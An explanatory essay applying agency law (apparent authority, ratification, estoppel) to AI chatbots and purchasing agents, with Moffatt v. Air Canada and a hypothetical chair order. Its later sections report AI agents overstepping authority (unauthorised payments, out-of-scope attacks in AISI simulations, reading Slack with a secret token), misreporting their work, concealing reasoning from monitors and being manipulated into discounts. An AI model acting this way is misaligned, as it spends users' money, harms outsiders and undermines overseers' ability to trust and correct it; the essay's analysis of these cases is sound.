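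The judges acknowledged, citing *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), that an agent with no power to approve a deal may still be the person the principal puts forward to announce that the deal has been approved. A chatbot could easily be in that position. If an insurer directs all questions about claims to its chatbot, a customer might reasonably believe a message that the claims department has approved a payment, even though nobody would expect the chatbot to decide claims itself.

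### When an outsider has to check

The two companies in *East Asia* also disagreed about how much an outsider must do to confirm an agent's authority. The seller argued that outsiders lose their protection if they fail to make reasonable inquiries. The buyer argued that they lose it only if they knew the agent lacked authority, or were dishonest, irrational or reckless.

The Privy Council preferred the stricter test and, as Bankside Chambers notes, declined to follow a 2010 Hong Kong ruling that at least six decisions in England and Wales had followed. American law leads to a similar result because § 2.03 protects only a reasonable belief.

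Several facts should have made the buyer in *East Asia* suspicious. The company was selling everything it owned, for a price it might never receive. The deal would have paid Joenoes and a colleague more than $500,000 that they had almost no other hope of recovering. The buyer could easily have checked whether the board had approved the sale by asking for a resolution or minutes.

A seller can accept a purchasing agent's ordinary order for 20 chairs without checking the agent's authority, because business would be very slow if sellers demanded proof of board approval for routine purchases. But if the agent suddenly orders 2,000 chairs for delivery to a private house, the seller should call the firm to check.

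### Secret limits and cancelled authority

Suppose the owner of a grocery store tells its manager, "You must not buy any sugar," and he orders some from a wholesaler that doesn't know about the ban. Under the current Restatement, the owner would normally be liable to the wholesaler if it knew the man managed the store, because grocery managers ordinarily buy sugar. The lawyers drafting the first Restatement argued about this case in 1928. Floyd Mechem, who was leading the project, thought the owner should not have to pay, but Warren Seavey, who soon succeeded him, disagreed.

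An instruction in a system prompt is similar to the owner's ban. A seller that writes "Never offer more than 10% off" in its bot's system prompt has limited the bot's actual authority, but customers can't see the limit. *Agency reimagined* (2026), by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, says that under Australian law, too, internal policies and instructions don't affect outsiders who haven't heard of them. This divides the risk fairly, since the seller can publish its limit or enforce it in software and the customer can do neither.

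Under § 3.11, an agent's apparent authority can also outlast its actual authority, continuing until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized. Suppose the firm's agent has bought furniture from the same seller every month for a year, and orders the chairs twenty minutes after the office manager's cancellation reaches the agent's inbox. The agent no longer has actual authority, but the seller has no reason to suspect this and can hold the firm to the purchase.

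The firm should therefore tell its regular sellers when it retires an agent, and cancel the accounts the agent used. A seller whose system rejects the agent's login is unlikely to be misled. Sellers have the same problem if they replace a chatbot but leave the old one running on a forgotten help page, because they could still have to honour what it offers.

### Estoppel and hidden principals

A person who has made no manifestation can still be liable through estoppel. Under § 2.05, this can happen if the person carelessly or intentionally causes an outsider to believe that a transaction is on that person's account, or knows about the mistaken belief and fails to take reasonable steps to correct it. In either case, the outsider must have justifiably relied on the belief and ended up worse off.

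In *Hoddeson v. Koos Bros.* (1957), a New Jersey woman paid cash for bedroom furniture to a man who greeted her in a furniture store. The furniture never came, and the store had no record of the sale. The court held that she had not proved apparent authority, but gave her a chance to show that the store had carelessly let an impostor pose as a salesman. A shop could face a similar claim if it left a fake sales bot on its website for a week after learning that hackers had put it there.

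English judges use the word "estoppel" more broadly and treat apparent authority as one form of it. They require the outsider to rely on the principal's representation, but making the contract is enough to show reliance. In American law, estoppel under § 2.05 requires a harmful change of position, while apparent authority does not.

Apparent authority doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know that a principal exists. The drafters in 1928 also considered a grocery whose manager runs it under his own name, so the wholesaler thinks he owns it. All the advisers agreed that the real owner should pay for the sugar he had forbidden the manager to buy. Under § 2.06(2), an undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably expect if the principal were known. If a furniture company sold chairs through a bot posing as an independent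 trader called Max, it couldn't use a secret price limit against Max's customers.

The second Restatement explained such cases by "inherent agency power", a power to bind the principal that came from the agency relationship alone. The third Restatement dropped the idea. DeMott objects that the idea gave no reason for making the principal liable and could protect outsiders who did not deserve protection. In 2000, an Indiana court used inherent agency power to hold a company to a contract even though the other party knew from earlier dealings that the company's president needed board approval.

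### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

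Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. The argument would have been surprising even about a human employee, since companies are commonly responsible for what their staff tell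 customers at work.

Rivers based his decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the misleading answer and lost money. The linked page was Air Canada's best defence, but Rivers said that customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate and should not have to check one part against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

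Other courts may give the decision little weight. In a message to a legal discussion list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

Moffatt could probably have succeeded through apparent authority too, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its site to answer customers' questions. If the airline had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error had still slipped through, it might have had a defence to negligence. That care would not have helped it against a claim based on apparent authority, because an agent's contract can bind a principal who isn't at fault. But Moffatt would have had to show that the chatbot's answer was a promise about the fare and formed part of the contract, whereas negligent misrepresentation also covers bad information that isn't a promise.

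### DeMott and Mik on the public's view of a chatbot

Although DeMott denies that software can be an agent in law, she thinks apparent authority could help in cases like Moffatt's. Mik quotes her suggestion, in her 2026 article, that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a "non-person tool" to the public. Customers can't find out what instructions the tool received or whether it is working properly, so a company couldn't escape liability by showing that it had never told its chatbot to give a particular answer.

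Mik replies that a tool's user is liable anyway and that customers may not see two separate parties. For example, someone using a shopping bot on Amazon's site might think of the bot simply as Amazon. She adds that the doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software ran unseen in the background or if two AI agents dealt with each other.

Mik is probably right about how most shoppers see a chatbot, but that does little to help the company. A shopper who sees only Amazon has at least as much reason to believe Amazon means what the bot writes. A court would not have to call the bot an agent to ask whether she reasonably believed the company had made the offer.

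Her claim that the doctrine is redundant is less convincing when the software makes an absurd offer, such as a sofa for $1. Apparent authority requires the outsider to reasonably believe that the software was authorized to make the offer. As with the mistaken order for 200 chairs, that belief would be unreasonable, so the company would not be bound and would not need to rely on the law of mistake.

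### The chatbot that gave 80% off

Reasonable belief would be the main issue in an incident that a small British business owner described anonymously on Reddit in February 2026. As Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then to keep raising it. The chatbot eventually generated a coupon code for 80% off. The shop's system did not accept the code, so the customer wrote it in the order's comments and paid a deposit on the order, which was worth more than £8,000. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

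Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should bind businesses to their chatbots' promises. The business chooses the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, while the customer can't tell which promises the business has authorized. The argument is strong in a case like Moffatt's, where the customer asked a simple question and believed the answer.

It is weaker for the customer in the Reddit story. A shop willing to sell at 80% off would be unlikely to make people argue for an hour first, and the failed code was another warning. But haggling alone should not count against a customer, because a seller that lets its software negotiate has invited people to ask for a better price.

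### A 40% discount on a $5,000 order

Suppose a chair seller's bot has a secret 10% cap on discounts but offers a customer 40% off a $5,000 order, and the customer accepts the $3,000 price. The lowest price within the cap was $4,500, so $1,500 is in dispute. The likely result depends on what the customer knew.

| What the customer knew | Is the seller bound at $3,000? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's home page advertised "up to 50% off". | Yes | The offer fits what the seller itself announced. |
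| The page invited customers to ask the bot for its best price, and sellers in this trade often give large discounts. | Probably | The seller showed that the bot could negotiate, and 40% was believable. |
| The bot had given the customer 40% off twice before, and the seller had delivered both orders. | Yes | By honouring the earlier discounts, the seller showed that it accepted them. |
| A notice above the chat limited the bot's discounts to 10%. | No | The customer could not reasonably believe that the bot had authority to give 40%. |
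| The bot wrote that its limit was 10% but that it would make an exception. | Probably not | The customer had learned of the limit, and only the bot's own word supported the exception. |
| The customer got the discount by pretending to be the seller's managing director. | No | The customer knew that the offer rested on a lie. |

If the seller is not bound at $3,000, the customer is not bound to pay $4,500 either, because the bot never offered that price. The seller can propose it, and the customer can accept or shop elsewhere. But if a manager notices the $3,000 price and ships the chairs anyway, the seller has probably ratified the deal.

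The customer might also use an AI agent, such as the firm's purchasing agent. If that agent's log shows that it loaded the page with the notice, the firm would have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed the 40% discount was authorized. When an offer is far below every other price, the purchasing agent should ask the seller's staff to confirm it before turning down other quotes.

A bot's mistake can also cost far more than a salesperson's because, as Thomson Geer points out, an AI agent can make thousands of decisions in seconds. If the bot gave 300 customers the same unauthorized discount before anyone noticed, honouring all the discounts would cost the seller $450,000 compared with selling at the cap. Customers who came only because they had read online that the bot was malfunctioning would have a much weaker claim to the discount.

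### Showing outsiders the limits

The seller can reduce this risk by changing what customers see. The easiest step is to give the bot a title that fits its job, since "Order tracking" suggests less authority than "Sales manager". But the title will do little to reduce the risk if the bot regularly negotiates prices and the seller honours those prices.

Outsiders can judge an agent's authority more precisely when its limits are published. isurv's *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd* summarizes a 1974 English case in which an auction catalogue stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make any representation about the property. The buyer claimed that the auctioneers had misled it by telephone about the local council's intentions. The judge held that the catalogue was an effective public limit on the auctioneers' authority.

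The chair seller could similarly write above the chat, "Our assistant can offer up to 10% off. Please ask our staff about larger discounts." The drawback is that every customer will now ask for 10%. The seller also has to put the notice where customers will see it before they accept an offer.

A notice that nothing the bot writes is binding would be harder to defend, because a seller that invites people to buy through its bot and also disowns all the bot's offers contradicts itself. Hinojosa has good reason to object to such boilerplate, which would let businesses save money on staff while customers paid for the bot's mistakes.

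For larger deals, the outsider may want credentials it can check, such as the signed payment mandates and delegation tokens described earlier. Outdated credentials can cause trouble for the principal. DeMott observes that when an agent carries a written statement of its authority, a third party may reasonably rely on it unless something raises a doubt, even if the principal has privately given the agent narrower instructions. If the firm's credential shows a limit of $6,000 but the firm has told its agent to spend no more than $5,000, a seller could still hold the firm to a $5,800 order. Credentials that expire after a day or two would reduce this risk and the risk from agents that the firm has retired.

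The seller should also have its pricing system refuse any discount above 10%. But a bot that can't create a 40% coupon can still write "40% off" in the chat, so the seller needs the published cap as well.

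## Judging whether the agent stayed within its authority, and who bears the loss

Suppose the AI agent has paid $6,400 for the 20 chairs. Someone at the firm now has to decide whether the agent exceeded its authority or the firm merely regrets its own order. A reviewer can apply the rules on authority in this order:

1. Collect what the firm manifested to the agent, counting only words and conduct from people entitled to instruct it. The $20,000 limit on the card was a permission, so it doesn't count.
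2. List the other facts of which the agent had notice at the moment it paid.
3. Decide how a reasonable person with that information would have read the order, and whether that person would have asked before paying.
4. Check whether the authority had lapsed or the firm had revoked it.
5. Find out what the seller knew about the agent's authority, and what the firm had led the seller to believe.

Steps 1 to 4 determine whether the agent had actual authority. Step 5 determines only whether the seller can hold the firm to the purchase if the agent lacked that authority. The reviewer should judge each act separately, because an agent may have authority to choose the chairs but not to accept the maintenance contract that comes with them.

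*Acting with AI* describes an incident that shows how the steps work. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

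Heyneman's request covered writing to people and proposing meetings, and perhaps paying a small booking fee. A reasonable assistant would not have read it as consent to a $31,000 payment, and could have waited a few hours for him to wake up. His request was still in force, so step 4 makes no difference. At step 5, the businessman would need something from Heyneman himself that suggested the agent could spend that much.

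*Acting with AI* accepts that a request for broad outreach can be read in more than one way. Its test would be whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or a route the agent chose without consulting him. That test is useful for large commitments but would be too strict for a $30 booking fee.

### DeMott's late letter

A reviewer usually knows how an act turned out, which makes it harder to judge fairly. DeMott gives the example of a literary agent who goes beyond her authority and afterwards receives a letter that widens it. Suppose an author has authorized her to sell only the British rights in a novel. On Tuesday she also sells the American rights, and on Wednesday she receives a letter, posted on Monday, with instructions to sell them.

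The author wanted the sale before the agent made it. But when the agent signed, she had received nothing that covered the American rights, so the sale was unauthorized. The author's letter did not ratify the sale either, because the author wrote it without knowing about the sale.

The agent did what the author wanted, but she would have signed the same contract if the author had told her in Monday's letter to keep the American rights. An author deciding whether to trust her with the next book should therefore treat the sale as a breach that happened to cause no loss.

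Luck matters even more when a developer uses past results to train a model. Suppose an AI agent overspends on 100 orders, and 70 of the firms don't mind. A reviewer who counts only the 30 complaints will miss the other 70 cases. If the developer trains the model on the reviewer's marks, the developer will reward it for overspending whenever it was lucky enough to avoid a complaint.

Bad luck should not count against an agent either. If the agent orders the chairs an hour before it receives the email about closing the office, the firm has bought 20 chairs it doesn't need, but the agent had authority to buy them.

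### Records, and the agent's own explanation

The reviewer needs evidence of what reached the agent and when. *Acting with AI* would make the log of the interaction the main evidence, because a user's intentions are hard to prove from a vague instruction. For the chair order, the log should include:

- every instruction, word for word, with its sender, the time it arrived and the time the software read it
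- the system prompt and the version of the model
- the pages, files and messages the agent loaded, as they stood at the time
- any summary that replaced earlier messages
- each action, the credential the agent used for it, and the response from the other system
- each approval request as the manager saw it, and her answer
- what the agent and the seller told each other about the agent's limits.

The firm should store the log where the agent can't edit it. The log can hold a lot of private information, especially if the agent works on email, so the firm should also restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

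The reviewer can ask the agent why it spent $6,400, but the answer is weak evidence. The model writes it after the event, and can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the choice or misstate what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to be dishonest. Both models sometimes misreported their work, for instance by claiming to have checked something they hadn't, and Sol did so about four times as often as Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

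Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence than a later explanation because it comes before the act. But OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol could, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to an admission in the reasoning than to the absence of one. For example, if the reasoning notes that an approval came from an automatic reply, the agent had notice that no person had approved. The absence of such a note is only very weak evidence that the agent lacked notice.

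### The UK AI Security Institute's simulations

A reviewer can apply the same procedure to thousands of test runs and count how often an agent exceeds its authority. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

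AISI ran the tests in simulation, with other language models generating the responses to everything the agent did, so the tests affected no live systems. It switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. OpenAI adds that the simulated assignments were difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident.

OpenAI's system card also reports that, in an earlier round of AISI's tests, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The omission did not authorize Astra to go out of scope. Whoever runs a security exercise can't consent to an attack on a stranger's software, so no reasonable reader would infer that consent. But the express limit cut the rate by a factor of about 30, which is a strong reason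 to write such limits down.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. But telling an agent to use its judgement doesn't authorize it to attack an outsider. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is normally a good sign, but it protects nobody if the agent treats any answer as a yes.

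The main doubt about these results is that Astra may have realized it was in a simulation. It often considered the possibility, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulated environment. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. However, OpenAI's card notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. Under the legal test, such a belief would have to be reasonable, and a few odd details in a web page are a poor basis for attacking its owner.

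AISI has also seen agents overstep on the live internet, during its own cybersecurity test comparing two simulated networks, which used seven models in 122 runs. AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI explains that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had intended. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI describes the agents' conduct as sustained and directed at real people and organizations.

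### Overreach in office work

OpenAI tested the same models on work closer to buying chairs, in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management applications. It deliberately made the tasks confusing, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before certain purchases.

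| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| All unintended outcomes, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All unintended outcomes, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy greatly changed Sol's purchases and had a smaller effect on Astra's. It didn't help with some other problems. For example, Astra wrongly sent out data at a rate of 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

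Astra therefore overstepped less than Sol in OpenAI's office tasks but more in AISI's simulations. This may be partly because AISI counted completed attacks, which a less capable model may start but fail to finish. OpenAI also trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, and it was testing its own product. Whatever the reason, a firm can't apply a single rate of overreach for a model to every kind of work.

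In another of OpenAI's tests, the models had just run into a barrier while working, such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. The purchasing agent would be doing the same thing if it tried another card after a payment was rejected.

OpenAI's next version was less reliable at staying within its limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October after internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

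Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. The two results may be connected, since a model that learns to work around obstacles may also work around limits its user set on purpose. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

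### What the tests show about ordinary use

The tests show that the models can exceed their authority and which conditions make this more likely. AISI and OpenAI chose difficult situations because easy ones would reveal few failures, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often an agent will overspend on office chairs.

OpenAI came closer to measuring ordinary use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept the earlier conversation unchanged, had each model produce the next turn, and simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times, or about once in 740.

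OpenAI's definition is close to the legal test, although the legal test depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood. Several of the flagged acts would fail both. In one, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, Astra added them directly to the database. In another, a user asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. PocketOS's agent had made the same mistake of treating a working credential as authority to use it.

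At Astra's rate, a firm that gave its agent 1,000 tasks a month would see seven or eight serious incidents a year. The real number could be lower, because buying furniture offers fewer chances to do damage than maintaining software. It could also be higher, because the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, which had become less revealing, and judged only one turn of each task.

A firm can test an agent on the firm's own work, but an agent can pass a small test and still sometimes exceed its authority. If an agent overspends on 3% of orders, it has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 test orders without overspending. After 100 clean runs, the firm therefore has good reason to think the rate is below about 3%, but that could still mean nearly 30 bad orders in 1,000. The firm should test with realistic orders, including unclear ones, and count unauthorized acts even when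 they turn out well.

### Ratification

Even if the reviewer finds that the $6,400 purchase was unauthorized, the firm may decide to keep the chairs. Under § 4.01, a principal ratifies an earlier act by showing that it accepts the act's legal effects, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that it does. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. The firm could ratify the purchase by writing to the seller to accept it, or by using the chairs for a month after reading the invoice.

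A principal can ratify an act only if the actor acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf (§ 4.03). The principal must also have existed at the time of the act and have legal capacity when it ratifies (§ 4.04). A company formed in July therefore can't ratify an order placed for it in June, though it can make a new contract.

Section 4.05 protects the seller from late ratification. If the seller learns that the agent had no authority and withdraws from the sale on Monday, the firm can't revive it on Tuesday. The older English rule was harsher. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), a company's managing director, acting without authority, accepted Lambert's offer for a property. Lambert withdrew the offer and the company then ratified the acceptance, but the Court of Appeal held him to the deal. The American rule is fairer because the English one lets the principal wait to see whether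 the bargain is good while the other side can't withdraw.

Under § 4.06, a ratification doesn't bind a principal who didn't realize they were missing material facts. Suppose the agent reports, "20 chairs ordered, arriving 24 June," and the manager replies, "Great, thanks." She hasn't ratified the overspending, because the report left out the price. If she writes, "I haven't seen the bill, but whatever it cost is fine," she has knowingly taken the risk.

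Software complicates the knowledge requirement. The firm's accounting system might pay the $6,400 invoice before anyone opens it. The payment would look like acceptance to the seller, even though no one at the firm knew the price. It should not count as ratification unless a court treats the firm as knowing everything its software has processed, which is the result DeMott warns about.

Under § 4.07, the firm must also accept the whole transaction or none of it. It can't keep the chairs and pay only $6,000. If the agent also signed a maintenance contract, the firm can keep the chairs and reject the maintenance only if the contract was a separate transaction.

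Ratification doesn't always release the agent. Under § 4.02, an agent can't rely on ratification against a principal who ratified to avoid a loss. If the firm keeps the chairs only because returning them would cost $900, it can still claim the amount overspent from a human buyer. With an AI agent, the reviewer should likewise record the purchase as unauthorized even if the firm is happy with the chairs.

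### Who pays for the $6,400 chairs

If a human buyer had apparent authority to spend $6,400, the firm has to pay the seller in full and can claim its loss from him, normally the extra $400. Arguing that the chairs were worth the money would be a weak defense, because the firm never agreed to buy better ones.

If the buyer had no apparent authority, the firm is not bound, but the seller can sue him. Under § 6.10, someone who claims to make a contract for another person, but lacks the power to bind that person, gives an implied warranty of authority. The buyer is therefore liable for the seller's loss, including the profit it expected. If the seller would have made $1,400 on the order and can't replace the sale, the buyer owes it $1,400. He owes nothing under the warranty if the firm ratifies the purchase, if he told the seller that he gave no warranty, or if the seller knew he lacked authority.

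Honesty does not excuse an agent who claims authority it lacks. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane, which had ended their authority. The English Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs because they had claimed an authority they no longer had, and the other side had no way to check.

An AI agent has no assets, so neither the firm nor the seller can recover anything from it. A seller that would have sued a human buyer will instead make its claim against the firm that ran the software, probably arguing that the firm placed the order through its own tool. The firm therefore usually bears the loss first, and then has to work out which company should reimburse it, which depends on what went wrong.

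| Cause of the overspending | Who could most easily have prevented it | Obstacle to recovering the money |
|---|---|---|
| The firm applied its $6,000 cap to each payment, and the agent made two. | The firm (user) | The firm has nobody else to claim from. |
| The rental company's software dropped the limit from a summary. | The rental company (deployer) | Its terms may exclude or cap its liability. |
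| The model ignored a clear limit that it had in front of it. | The developer | The firm may have no contract with the developer, and tort law often doesn't cover purely financial loss. |
| Hidden text on the seller's page told the agent to add accessories. | The seller | The firm has to prove what the page contained. |

Contract terms often matter more than fault. Suppose the rental agreement limits the company's liability to the fees paid in the past year, and the firm pays $30 a month. The firm can then recover at most $360. That covers most of a $400 overspend but very little of the loss if the agent orders 200 chairs instead of 20. The agreement may also make the firm responsible for everything the agent buys.

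*Acting with AI* proposes a standard that would help a court decide whether a developer was at fault. Under it, a "Reasonable Agent" would verify constraints, be open about what it doesn't know, confirm its plan with the user as the work develops, and keep a log that investigators can use. An agent that paid without comparing the total with the $6,000 limit would fail the first requirement.

For a single purchase, it makes sense to leave a small loss with the firm, since the firm can set a cap in its payment system. The argument changes if the same fault affects many customers. If a model overspends by $400 at each of 10,000 firms, the total loss is $4 million, but no firm will sue over its own $400. The developer or the rental company can see the pattern and fix the fault. Before renting an agent, a firm should therefore ask the rental company to promise a refund for any purchase that breaks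 a limit recorded in the log. The rental company might reasonably insist that the firm also use a payment cap.

### American rules on unauthorized payments

The firm probably cannot use the Truth in Lending Act to shift the loss to its card issuer. The Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The limit generally covers business cards too, although a firm with ten or more employee cards may agree to different terms with the issuer. But a use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Here, the firm let the agent use the card and benefited by receiving 20 new chairs.

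Courts have already applied this definition to overspending. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit did not protect the cardholder, because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A firm that gives its AI agent a card with a $20,000 limit and a private instruction to spend no more than $6,000 is in much the same position.

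The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' accounts, so it could apply to the self-employed designer if her shopping agent uses her personal account. It doesn't protect her against transfers by someone she gave her card or login details to, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorized to make them. It is unsettled whether software, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person. When she stops using the agent, she should tell her bank as well as the rental company.

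The Act doesn't cover business accounts. Many transfers from business accounts fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a bank treat an order as the customer's if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. An AI agent using the firm's own credentials will pass the procedure, so the firm will usually bear the loss.

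Under these rules, the bank or card issuer has little responsibility for limits it never saw. The firm is in a stronger position if the limit is included with the payment. If the agent had shown the seller a signed mandate for $6,000, the seller could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent had authority to spend $6,400.

### California's AB 316

If the firm or the seller sues a company that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed them, California law bars the company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, in Civil Code section 1714.46, comes from Assembly Bill 316 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company in California could not defend itself by suggesting, as Air Canada apparently did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

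The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff still needs a claim in contract or tort to rely on it. It also doesn't cancel a liability cap in a rental agreement. Because the section applies to harm that AI is alleged to have caused, it fits a claim for damages better than a seller's claim for an unpaid price.

Defendants can still raise other arguments, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Suppose the firm has a valid negligence claim against the developer for the extra $400. The developer can't argue that the model acted alone, but it can point out that the firm gave the agent a card with a $20,000 limit and no spending cap. If a jury put a quarter of the fault on the firm, the developer would owe $300.
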